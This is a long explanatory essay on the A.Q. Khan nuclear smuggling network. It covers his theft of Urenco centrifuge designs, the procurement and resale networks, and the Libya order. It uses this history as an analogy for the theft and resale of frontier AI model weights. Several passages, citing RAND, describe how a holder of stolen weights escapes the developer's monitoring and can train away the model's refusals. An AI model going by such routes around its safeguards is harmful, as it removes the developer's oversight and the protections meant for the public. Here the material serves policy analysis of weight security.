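# The A.Q. Khan network and the private resale of state weapons secrets, from centrifuges to AI model weights

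## What a nuclear weapons programme needs and what model weights are

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built his country's uranium-enrichment programme and then sold the technology to other states. He had taken the designs in the 1970s from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Between about 1987 and 2003, he and a network of private brokers, engineers and workshops supplied Iran, Libya and, by his own later admission, North Korea. They sold centrifuge designs, parts and some complete machines, and Libya also received drawings of a nuclear weapon. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes the network as offering "one-stop shopping" by the late 1990s. The network collapsed within months of October 2003, when Western governments diverted the BBC China,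 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Khan said no official had authorised the sales, but many experts doubted this.

In the AI case, the secret would be a file of numbers, the weights of a trained model. Whether a trade like Khan's could develop around such a file depends first on what a holder can do with each kind of secret.

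### Why enriched uranium is the hard part

Making a nuclear weapon takes three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and fitting that weapon to an aircraft or missile. The first is the most difficult, according to both the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, and a 2008 article in *Physics Today*. Published information can't supply the material, but the basic principles of bomb design had been public for decades by 1993, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought a dedicated programme could work out the remaining engineering.

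Pakistan's history bears this out. Khan has said that Pakistan began enriching uranium in 1978 and produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, so the step took five years even with European designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) quotes a 1986 US government memorandum, which concluded that Pakistan had enough of the material for at least one device and had thereby overcome "the last major obstacle to nuclear weapons".

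Uranium for a weapon is difficult to make because only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. According to *The A. Q. Khan network*, a Norwegian defence study (Breivik and Toft, 2007), most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, whereas weapons-grade uranium usually contains more than 93 per cent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the usual separation methods exploit their small difference in mass.

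A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a uranium compound that can be handled as a gas. The rotation presses the heavier molecules towards the wall, and the machine gives off two streams, one a little richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one a little poorer.

A programme needs many centrifuges because each one barely raises the concentration of uranium-235 and handles only a little gas. Engineers therefore connect them in a cascade, one after another to raise the enrichment and side by side to raise the quantity. Libya's largest order from Khan was for 10,000 machines of the more advanced type. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. They also estimate that each machine needed roughly 100 components, or about a million in all, which helps explain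 why the network needed workshops as well as drawings.

Centrifuges also suited Khan's customers because they have a civilian use and are easy to hide. They are the standard way to make reactor fuel, so a state can claim a peaceful reason for owning them, yet a plant sized to fuel a single commercial reactor could produce highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. According to a *Physics Today* article, a plant's electricity use per square metre is comparable to that of a food services facility. The building can look like any other industrial shed.

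P-1 and P-2 are Pakistan's first and second centrifuge types, both of which Physics Today traces to early Urenco designs. Accounts differ on which Urenco partner's design lay behind the P-1. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) traces it to a German machine, while Albright and Hinderstein write that inspectors who saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003 recognised a Dutch design, so "European" is the safest description. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced its P-1s with the better P-2, which left Khan with surplus equipment to sell. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, calls the P-1s and P-2s that went to Libya L-1s and L-2s.

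### Designs, parts, material and advice

A state that cannot develop enrichment on its own can buy designs, parts, material or advice, but some of these are worth far more to it than others. Libya bought all four from the Khan network and later opened its programme to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) is the fullest account of what Libya received.

Designs are drawings, manuals and manufacturing instructions for a centrifuge or for the weapon itself. They cost almost nothing to copy, but their value depends on what the buyer's industry can make. Libya received design documents for the L-1 centrifuge and some components in January 1991, and its officials later felt that the information was not worth what they had paid. A decade later the network supplied Libya with documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. Libya said it did nothing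 with them, and the IAEA concluded that the country could not have made the components.

Parts range from a single component to a complete machine, and it makes sense to include machine tools, since they let a buyer make parts at home. A buyer with most of a centrifuge's parts still has no working centrifuge. Components for Libya's 10,000 L-2 centrifuges began arriving in quantity in December 2002, but the shipments never included the rotating parts, and a year later Libya could not assemble one complete machine from them.

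The nuclear material traded through the network was mostly UF6 to feed into centrifuges. Libya, which could not make its own, received about two tonnes in 2000 and 2001, and the IAEA could not establish where it had come from. Weapons-grade uranium would be far more valuable to a buyer, who would not have to enrich it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a transfer of weapons-usable material would "leapfrog the bulk of the international technical controls". No investigation has shown that Khan sold any such material.

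Advice includes training, troubleshooting and telling a buyer what to acquire. It is the main way to pass on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can't get from drawings and manuals. The network trained Libyans and offered continuing help with assembling and running the plant. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that experienced weapon designers who sold their services could speed up a programme considerably, mostly by steering it away from designs that would not work. Advice can also put a buyer off. When Khan told a senior Libyan official in January 1984 what enrichment would require, the official decided that it was beyond Libya's means, and Khan made no sale for years.

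### The rules that applied, and to whom

The central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state acquire them. Every other member agrees not to make or receive nuclear weapons, not to seek help in making them, and to accept IAEA safeguards. The treaty also forbids all members to export specialised enrichment equipment to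 a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material processed in it is under safeguards.

Safeguards are a system of accounting for nuclear material, backed by seals, surveillance and regular inspection. They are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react, but they do not physically prevent it. Inspectors mostly visited sites the state had declared. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the treaty gave the IAEA no "hunting license" for undeclared plants. The agency could request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but by then it had carried out such inspections at undeclared facilities only in Iraq.

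Pakistan never signed the NPT. It would have had to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and give up the bomb. Because it stayed out, it broke no treaty when it built one, as Breivik and Toft point out, and the IAEA had no right to inspect its centrifuge plants, which Pakistan never opened to it. (States outside the treaty can still make agreements with the agency, and Pakistan signed a safeguards agreement in September 2026, according to Pakistan Observer's *Responsible nuclear state* (2026).) Libya, which bought from Khan, violated its safeguards agreement by importing UF6 and building a centrifuge facility without telling the IAEA. The treaty placed no duty on Pakistan, where the technology came from, so inspectors had a legal claim only on the buyer.

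That left export controls, which could at least reach the European and Asian firms that made the goods. India's nuclear test of 1974 prompted the main supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. The group is voluntary, and its guidelines have legal force only in countries that write them into national law. The original guidelines covered items made specially for nuclear use, and for more than a decade the group did not meet regularly. It added a list of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and civilian uses, only in 1992, after investigators had seen how much of Iraq's secret programme relied on ordinary industrial goods. By then Khan had been buying for well over a decade and selling for about five years.

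The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1993 that controls and safeguards together had made it very difficult for a would-be nuclear state to buy a complete, ready-to-run enrichment plant. Within ten years the Khan network was assembling one for Libya. This was possible partly because some countries were outside the system. The IAEA names thirteen countries with firms or other entities involved in the L-2 order, and five of them (Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are not on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of participants. The other eight are on the list, though Turkey joined only in 2000. In those countries the weak point was more often the paperwork. An exporter may have to produce an end-user certificate, which tells the authorities who will finally use a product, and the network falsified this kind of information.

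### What model weights are

A trained AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how developers could protect weights from theft. It concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those models are now old, but weights are worth stealing because training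 a model costs so much more than running it. A thief also needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though RAND thinks the architecture might be inferred from the weights themselves. The file ran to terabytes in 2024, which gives a defender some chance of noticing the theft, although a few terabytes fit on an ordinary disk.

Some models are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the weights for anyone to download, so there is no point in guarding any particular copy. A developer also cannot undo a leak. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the day had leaked permanently. The clearer case was the leak of a Meta language model in 2023. Distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs, can copy some of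 a model's ability without access to its weights.

Developers add safeguards to stop people from using a model for purposes such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, where it can screen what users type and what the model returns, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. None of these apply to someone running a stolen copy elsewhere. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but this training works by adjusting the weights, and someone who holds the weights can train them further until the refusals weaken or disappear. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse because the holder would have to supply the missing knowledge. RAND concludes that using a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

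Model weights can be copied like a design, but what they save the buyer is closer to what weapons-grade uranium would save, because the long and expensive step is already done. Khan is not known to have sold such uranium, so weights do not fit neatly under any one of the four things his network sold. Libya had centrifuge drawings for more than a decade and never enriched any uranium. A buyer of weights would have a working model as soon as it had the computers and a few people able to set it up, and those may be much easier to find than a million centrifuge parts. Parts and advice would still matter, but probably less than they did for centrifuges.

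Khan stole the designs, built the plant and sold the product himself. A state that wanted the weights of a frontier model would more likely send its intelligence service to steal them from the AI company. The people in a position to resell them would then be the operators who took the file or the engineers who keep the model running. The Khan case bears on whether those people would pass copies to a third party, for money or for reasons of their own.

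## How Khan took centrifuge designs from Europe and turned a buying network into a selling one

### The theft

Khan gained access to Urenco's secrets through an ordinary job. In May 1972, soon after finishing a doctorate in metallurgy, he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. FDO wanted someone to strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges, and his professors recommended him.

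Urenco's rules required a joint committee of the three partner governments to approve any foreigner who would see the kind of classified material FDO handled. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril* (2010), FDO avoided asking for approval by telling the Dutch authorities that Khan would work only on metallurgy and would see nothing secret enough to require it. His supporters at the firm added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle. The Dutch security service looked into him and found nothing suspicious, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs cleared him for low-level Dutch information only. According to Breivik and Toft, the clearance also rested on his marriage to a Dutch woman, but his wife was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport.

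The limits on his clearance had little effect. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, which he had no clearance to enter, and he kept going back with his employers' consent. He knew German and Dutch, so in 1974 FDO had him help translate a backlog of German documents, some of which described the most advanced centrifuge of the time. During this work he had 16 days of unsupervised access to highly classified designs. He took packets of drawings home. FDO also agreed to let his wife translate classified documents, although she had no clearance.

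India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his help. Bhutto wrote in the margin that "he seems to be talking sense" and passed the letter to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC). Its representative in Brussels, S.A. Butt, confirmed that Khan worked on centrifuges, and Khan met Bhutto in Karachi that December. According to *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006), the Pakistanis sent Khan back to the Netherlands to collect what he could, and during 1975 he reportedly gave Butt design information and suppliers' names regularly.

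Breivik and Toft know of no evidence that Pakistan planted Khan at FDO or that he took the job in order to spy. Investigators in a classified Dutch inquiry in 1979 also thought it unlikely. It's harder to say when he started spying. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him early in his time at FDO. Neighbours recalled cars with diplomatic plates outside his house in the spring of 1974, and a UCN employee told investigators that Khan had made inquiries that year at German and Swiss firms that supplied Urenco. Some of this may have happened before his letter to Bhutto, in which case Khan's account of acting out of patriotism after the Indian test is incomplete. But the neighbours came forward only after the investigation had begun, and nobody has shown what the visitors wanted.

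Pakistan's first purchases drew suspicion to Khan. In August 1975 Butt tried to buy a component that another firm had developed specially for Urenco. He claimed to work for a Belgian nuclear company, but the seller became suspicious and made inquiries that reached UCN. That autumn the Pakistani embassy in Brussels sent a French company an order that the company's staff could trace to a particular UCN report, and UCN connected the order with Khan. Then UCN officials overheard him questioning suppliers at a trade fair in Basel. FDO moved him to less sensitive work. Security officers followed him but found no clear evidence of espionage, and on 15 December 1975 he left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday. He resigned by letter the next month, and FDO sent him a testimonial wishing him luck.

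Most accounts assume that Khan left with centrifuge designs, assembly instructions and a list of about 100 companies that supplied FDO and Urenco. The Dutch government did not try to establish what was missing, and Albright writes that it also failed to tell Britain and Germany, although its treaty with them required it to. There was no proper inquiry until 1979. By then, according to *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007), the *Washington Post* had named Khan as the engineer who left Almelo with lists of subcontractors and "probably blueprints for the plant".

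In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of stealing centrifuge information and sentenced him to four years in prison. He appealed, and two years later the case collapsed because the authorities had never properly served him with the summons. The government decided not to prosecute him again, saying that Pakistani security made him impossible to reach. Yet he visited the Netherlands several times in the 1980s, and nobody arrested him, reportedly because the CIA preferred to watch him.

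Khan treated the dismissal as proof of his innocence and said everything he had used was already in print. The machines later found among his customers make this very hard to believe. A British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003 and, according to Corera, found them identical to the ones he remembered, down to the tolerances of the parts.

### The buying network

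Pakistan could not make most of what a centrifuge plant needed. Khan decided to buy it, because he thought the project would fail if it waited for Pakistani industry to catch up. This made the list of suppliers at least as useful as the drawings, since the firms on it already had the skills and machine tools, and many had made the same parts for Urenco.

Khan started at PAEC in 1976 but soon had his own laboratory at Kahuta, later renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). His buyers visited European businessmen at home, showed them drawings taken from Urenco and asked for a price. If a businessman said $1,000, Corera reports, they might offer $1,500, and the extra money also gave him a reason to keep quiet. Fitzpatrick, who edited *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a study of the Khan network by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), also puts the premium at up to 50 per cent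 in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007). Pakistani embassies helped with the buying, and diplomatic bags carried material home.

Khan also bought from old friends. Henk Slebos had studied metallurgy with him at Delft and worked for another Urenco subcontractor until 1976. His employer later said he had fired Slebos after Urenco complained about his curiosity. Slebos then went into business for himself and supplied Khan for almost three decades.

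The best-documented early purchase is an order for thousands of tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, from the Dutch company VDT, which already supplied UCN. Khan had asked VDT about such tubes in late 1975, on behalf of one of his "connections", and the company's drawing for him drew on classified UCN information. Nobody took up that first offer, but the business went ahead once he was in Pakistan. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, which draws on secret Dutch files and court records, found that 6,200 tubes left the Netherlands between November 1976 and September 1979. Customs officers at Schiphol airport stopped a last batch of 300. (Breivik and Toft call them unfinished rotor tubes and credit two Dutch firms with the delivery. Albright says that the tubes Khan first asked about were raw material for a different part that is also hard to make.)

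VDT's managers were convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs knew of the order from the start. In April 1977, with officials from the ministry and the security service present, Slebos's former employer told a UCN security officer that Slebos had asked him to work on a sample tube and had shown him what looked like centrifuge drawings. The security service decided not to investigate Slebos, and he took the work to a French company that was also a UCN subcontractor. Two UCN employees came across the tubes there by chance in 1979.

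The Dutch government asked the suppliers to stop, but it had no specific ban to invoke, and the order was too large for them to give up. When prosecutors finally took VDT to court in 1984, they lost because they could not prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges, and it was not enough that a buyer might use them that way. Many of Khan's purchases were protected in the same way, since export controls at the time often missed dual-use goods and unfinished parts. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments always complied with the controls then in force.

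Even a conviction brought only a light penalty. Slebos was caught in 1983 exporting an American-made measuring instrument without a licence, and an appeals court reduced his one-year prison sentence to a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders (about €9,000).

European firms sold to Pakistan because it paid well. Khan said that they "literally begged us to buy their equipment" (Clary, 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*). He had reason to flatter himself, but Dutch records support his claim. FDO, the firm he had deceived, sent its sales manager to Pakistan three times and in 1979 had Pakistani orders worth 1.3 million guilders. The manager briefed Dutch security before and after each trip.

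Governments had more mixed reasons. Ruud Lubbers, the minister responsible in 1975 and later prime minister, has said he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment" and saw Khan as a commercial threat who might pass Urenco's secrets to American or Japanese competitors. Corera adds that European officials did not believe a country like Pakistan could master enrichment. That belief probably helped Khan as much as any gap in the law, because officials who held it had no urgent reason to close the gaps.

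### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had highly enriched uranium and its need for foreign parts should have levelled off, but Khan began ordering about twice as many components as the programme required. Breivik and Toft report that Western intelligence services could not work out why. In hindsight the extra parts look like stock for export, although many of Kahuta's early centrifuges had broken down, so a large order for spares would have made some sense. Some of the extra parts may have gone straight to Dubai for storage or resale without reaching Pakistan, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of the IISS dossier.

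Khan also had the P-1 equipment that KRL no longer needed as it moved to the P-2. This equipment was obsolete in Pakistan but years ahead of anything his customers had. The surplus is the usual explanation for the first exports. It fits the 1994 sale, when the network sent Iran used P-1 parts from Pakistan's own plant, better than it fits the first known deal, in Dubai in 1987, because KRL had only recently started on the P-2 by then.

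The 1987 offer was a handwritten page with prices. It listed a disassembled sample P-1 centrifuge, drawings for the machine and for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran reportedly paid about $3 million for part of this, chiefly designs. It also received information on suppliers so that it could do some of the buying itself. The first sale therefore consisted largely of the drawings and list of companies that Khan had taken from the Netherlands twelve years earlier, and he could sell both without giving up anything Pakistan used. Someone with stolen model weights could likewise sell a copy while still using the original.

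Khan was not at the Dubai meeting, Corera says, and he received less than a quarter of the proceeds. Those reported to have taken part include Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who had long supplied Khan, and S. Mohamed Farouq and his nephew Buhary Syed Ali Tahir, businessmen from a Dubai computer company that had sold Khan computers. Corera thinks the businessmen largely drove the deal. They had made money from Pakistan and saw no reason to stop at one customer. Several of Pakistan's European suppliers also supplied Iraq's nuclear programme, so the idea of serving more than one bomb programme need not have come from Khan. According to a passage from the dossier quoted by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, exports offered Khan's European partners much more money than Pakistan's secret budget had, and many of them stayed with him for that reason.

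Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the export business grew out of one part of Pakistan's procurement network. The brokers, front companies, bank accounts and transport routes were already in place. KRL could move cargo in and out of Pakistan with almost no inspection, and the covert supply of arms to Afghanistan also helped hide secret shipments. Western governments had deliberately used export controls to keep the pieces of an enrichment plant scattered among many firms and countries. Khan had spent a decade and a great deal of Pakistan's money bringing them together, and Clary points out that other governments would pay to avoid repeating that work.

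It is uncertain whether Iran or Khan's network made the first approach in 1987. Iran had already asked Pakistan's government for sensitive technology and got nothing substantial. Also in 1987, KRL's scientists began publishing papers on advanced centrifuges, and foreign intelligence officers noticed.

The brokers are the part of this story least likely to recur in the same form with AI model weights. Pakistan needed them because it had to buy thousands of parts abroad, and in the process it trained a group of outsiders who knew the goods and the customers. A state that stole model weights and already owned enough computers could run the model without brokers. Fewer outsiders would then be looking for a second buyer, and an insider who wanted to sell would have to find customers some other way.

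### Why Khan sold

In his televised confession, Khan said that he had acted in good faith but made errors of judgment, which explains little about his motives. Researchers have had to infer the rest from what he sold, to whom and on what terms, and they disagree.

Money is the obvious candidate for Khan's motive. He owned several luxury estates in Pakistan, a villa on the Caspian Sea and a hotel in Mali, far more than his salary could explain. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Clary's thesis identifies Khan and his associates as the clearest beneficiaries of the trade and points to bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere. In October 1990 an intermediary acting for Khan offered Iraq enrichment technology and a bomb design for $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on everything the network bought for the programme. Albright and Hinderstein note that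 the Iraqi intelligence officers who took down the offer thought the motive was money.

Corera doesn't accept this as the main explanation for Khan himself, because Khan could have grown very rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own purchases without the risks of selling abroad. This is a fair objection to the evidence of his houses and hotel, which either kickbacks or foreign sales could have paid for, but it does less to explain why he charged Iraq a commission.

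Corera puts more weight on resentment. Western governments had tried since the late 1970s to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, and Khan came to hate the idea that a few states could keep nuclear weapons and forbid them to everyone else. Some evidence for this dates from the time of the sales, so it is more persuasive than anything he or his government said after his arrest. In the technical papers that KRL published from 1987, Khan wrote that he wanted "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy" around enrichment. But the papers also helped the business, because potential buyers could learn from them what KRL could do.

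Sympathy for other Muslim countries is the weakest of the proposed motives, at least on its own. Albright and Hinderstein include pan-Islamism alongside profit, and most of Khan's known customers and prospects were Muslim states. A column in Bangladesh's *Daily Star*, "AQ Khan, pilfering and the honour of Pathans", reports that a Pakistani government investigation found he had helped Iran and Libya for ideological reasons and not for money. But Pakistani officials have also described him as obsessed with personal gain. Muslim solidarity also doesn't explain his dealings with North Korea, which is not a Muslim country. It is an unlikely reason for the offer to Iraq, because Iran was already a customer and the two countries had ended an eight-year war only two years earlier, so Khan would have been arming both sides.

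Prestige explains Khan's deal with North Korea better than it explains his secret sales to Iran and Libya, which could not have made him more famous at home. KRL and PAEC were bitter rivals, and KRL employed at least 20 journalists to promote itself and run PAEC down. By the late 1990s PAEC had the job of turning Pakistan's nuclear material into usable weapons, and Khan's importance was shrinking. The IISS dossier suggests that centrifuges may have helped him get North Korean missile technology sooner. He tested a missile based on it in 1998, a year before PAEC had an alternative ready. There is little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan or his associates for the centrifuges, which counts against money as the motive for that deal.

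None of the four motives accounts for every deal. Money fits the dealings with Iran, Iraq and Libya, and rivalry with PAEC fits those with North Korea. Resentment probably made all these dealings easier for Khan to justify, since he would not have felt guilty about breaking rules he thought illegitimate.

The motives of Khan's partners are easier to understand. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, calls greed the central motivation of most of the main players, who were well-off Westerners with no stake in Pakistan's quarrels. Slebos considered himself Khan's best friend, so loyalty may also have motivated him. But when he explained why he kept supplying Pakistan after an official warning, he said he was short of money and knew he risked a fine.

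## How the network filled an order

Libya's order for L-2 centrifuges was the largest the Khan network is known to have taken, and investigators on several continents later reconstructed much of it. Libya asked for 5,000 machines and then for 10,000. The network had to get about a million parts made and shipped without export authorities working out what they were for.

### The request

The Malaysian Inspector General of Police's (2004) account of the dealings with Libya relies largely on what Tahir, the Dubai businessman, told officers. Khan and Tahir met the head of Libya's nuclear programme in Istanbul in 1997, and the Libyans asked for centrifuges. More meetings followed until 2002, one in Casablanca and several in Dubai. According to the IAEA, Libya had gone back to the network in 1995 for L-2 technology, but its first delivery, in 1997, was 20 assembled L-1s and parts for 200 more.

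Two sample L-2 centrifuges reached Libya in September 2000. Albright and Hinderstein report that one was unfit for use with UF6. The IAEA places the order for 5,000 machines after this delivery, whereas Albright and Hinderstein place it in the late 1990s. Work on the plant that would serve the centrifuges began in South Africa in early 2000, so Libya and the network had probably agreed on the outline of a plant before Libya decided how many machines to order.

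Libya wanted a complete facility. Its order included equipment to feed UF6 into the centrifuges and draw off the products, piping between the machines, vacuum equipment and drive systems. Libya also ordered a machine shop, code-named Workshop 1001, to make spare or additional centrifuges. It discussed buying 20 tonnes of UF6 and received about two.

Pakistan's cast-offs could not fill this order because Pakistan was still using the P-2, so the network decided to have Libya's machines made elsewhere. Khan also lost his post at KRL in March 2001, which must have made it harder to draw on the laboratory's stores and workshops. Breivik and Toft describe the factory the network set up in Malaysia as a substitute for Kahuta.

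### Dividing the work

Khan provided the technology and dealt with the Libyans. Tahir organised the manufacturing and handled the money from his base in Dubai, where his family's computer company served as a front. Engineers and businessmen working under or alongside them each handled one part of the order, and most of them had supplied Pakistan in the 1980s.

*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) counts roughly half a dozen key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. The network chose each workshop to make a particular kind of part, based on the materials and machines it required. No workshop had to make a complete centrifuge, so the network could use ordinary engineering firms in countries that had never enriched uranium.

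The best known of these firms was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which had a factory with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, Malaysia. It belonged to an oil-services group part-owned by the son of Abdullah Badawi, Malaysia's prime minister from 2003. Tahir had planned to make the centrifuge parts in Turkey but turned to SCOPE in 2001, saying they were for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which needed no export licence, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and machined it into stationary parts.

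The Tinner family handled the engineering at SCOPE. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. His son Urs joined the factory as a technical consultant in April 2002 and set up machine tools bought through his father and a company owned by his brother Marco.

Sources disagree about the value of SCOPE's order. Breivik and Toft report that Tahir signed a US$13 million contract for 25,000 components in December 2001. The Malaysian police put the order at about 13 million ringgit, or about US$3.4 million at the time. The police had the company's records, so the US$13 million figure looks like ringgit mistaken for dollars.

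The number of components doesn't quite fit either. The police list of SCOPE parts found aboard the BBC China totals 25,442 pieces, and SCOPE had sent other shipments. Albright and Hinderstein credit the factory with 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. SCOPE's records show 14 types of part, out of roughly 100 in each machine, so 15 per cent is about right if the factory was to supply those types for all 10,000 machines. But that would have meant at least 140,000 pieces. The figure of 25,000 probably covers an instalment or the seized cargo.

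Turkish workshops assembled the centrifuges' motors, power supplies and magnets from subcomponents they imported from Europe and elsewhere. Tahir told the police that one Turkish engineer, Gunas Jireh, had supplied aluminium castings and a dynamo, and that another, Selim Alguadis, had supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators.

The equipment for handling the gas came from South Africa, which had enriched uranium for its own bombs under apartheid. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had once worked for the vacuum-technology company Leybold Heraeus, was responsible for this part of the order. He knew Gerhard Wisser, whose firm near Johannesburg, Krisch Engineering, had been Leybold's local agent. Wisser found a manufacturer, Johan Meyer of Tradefin Engineering, and lent him an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve the drawings and help supervise the work. Wisser, Meyer and Geiges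 all lived in South Africa and had worked on its nuclear programme under apartheid.

Wisser told police that the business began by chance at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004). By his account, Tahir asked whether Wisser's company could make "certain pipe work systems" and offered a generous commission for finding someone who could. Wisser, who was going through an expensive divorce, was interested. But the dinner may not have been a chance meeting. According to the prosecutors' charge sheet, as reported in the Mail & Guardian's *SA’s nuclear bazaar* (2006), he had already travelled to Dubai in July 1999 for technical discussions with Lerch and others.

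The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer complained about them, and he called the 18-inch stack "the beast". He still built a two-storey system of steel pipes, pumps and valves. By May 2003 Tradefin had assembled and tested it. His staff then took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers in the order needed for reassembly. A South African official estimated that it weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million. The Los Angeles Times reported that it would have served 1,000 centrifuges, but the later charge sheet gives 5,832. The higher number fits the order better because it is a little above the 5,000 machines Libya first requested.

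Tahir told police that Peter Griffin, a British engineer, was responsible for the machine tools that Workshop 1001 needed. He said Griffin had drawn up the workshop's plan, supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. Griffin has denied any part in sales to Libya. British and Emirati investigators looked into his family's firm and dropped the matter without charges, and he won damages from a London newspaper that had reported he had been found guilty in Malaysia.

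Griffin has never hidden his views on Pakistan's bomb, though. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American think tank, he told the journalist Steve Coll that the world was safer if everybody had a big stick than if only a couple of people did. The remark shows that he did not object in principle to such a sale, but it is not evidence that he made one. The specific claims against him depend heavily on Tahir.

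### Moving the goods

A typical part crossed at least three borders. A workshop imported metal or subcomponents, made the part and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate. Tahir's people repacked it there and shipped it to Libya. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once. Dubai's free zone imposed few checks on goods in transit, and sending parts through it hid the buyer from the supplier.

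SCOPE's paperwork shows that a single exporter had to lie very little. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai, and the documents recorded this accurately. Malaysian law did not require a licence for the parts. Police found no document linking SCOPE to Libya, and they concluded that only Tahir and Urs Tinner knew the parts were going on to Libya. For at least one earlier consignment, in August 2002, the packing list named Griffin's old company, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods delivered to a different Dubai firm.

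More sensitive items required more lying. For the South African plant, the network drew up a false contract for water-treatment equipment bound for Jordan, signed by a "Professor Tahir", and planned to ship the containers through Mozambique. Wisser had already forged order forms in 1995 to obtain Leybold vacuum equipment for Pakistan, an offence he later admitted (South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction, 2007).

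The network sometimes benefited when a country it operated in belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. South Africa and Turkey were both members by 2000, and Albright and Hinderstein point out that firms in member states could import from other members with almost no checks on how they would use the goods. The network could bring controlled equipment into a country that the supplier's government trusted and ship the finished product from there. Where controls were stricter, it ordered items just below the specifications on the control lists or in quantities too small to attract attention.

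Splitting up the cargo also limited the damage from a seizure. Besides the five containers from Malaysia, the BBC China was carrying Turkish parts, which the searchers in Italy missed. Tahir claimed he got another Turkish consignment to Libya two weeks later.

### Paying for them

Libya paid the network, which paid its suppliers, so few of the suppliers ever dealt with Libya. Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million from Libya, according to the Mail & Guardian's summary of reporting by Der Spiegel. American officials put the whole deal at about $100 million. By Tahir's account, Iran had paid much less in the mid-1990s, about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuges. He said the money arrived in two briefcases at a Dubai apartment that Khan used.

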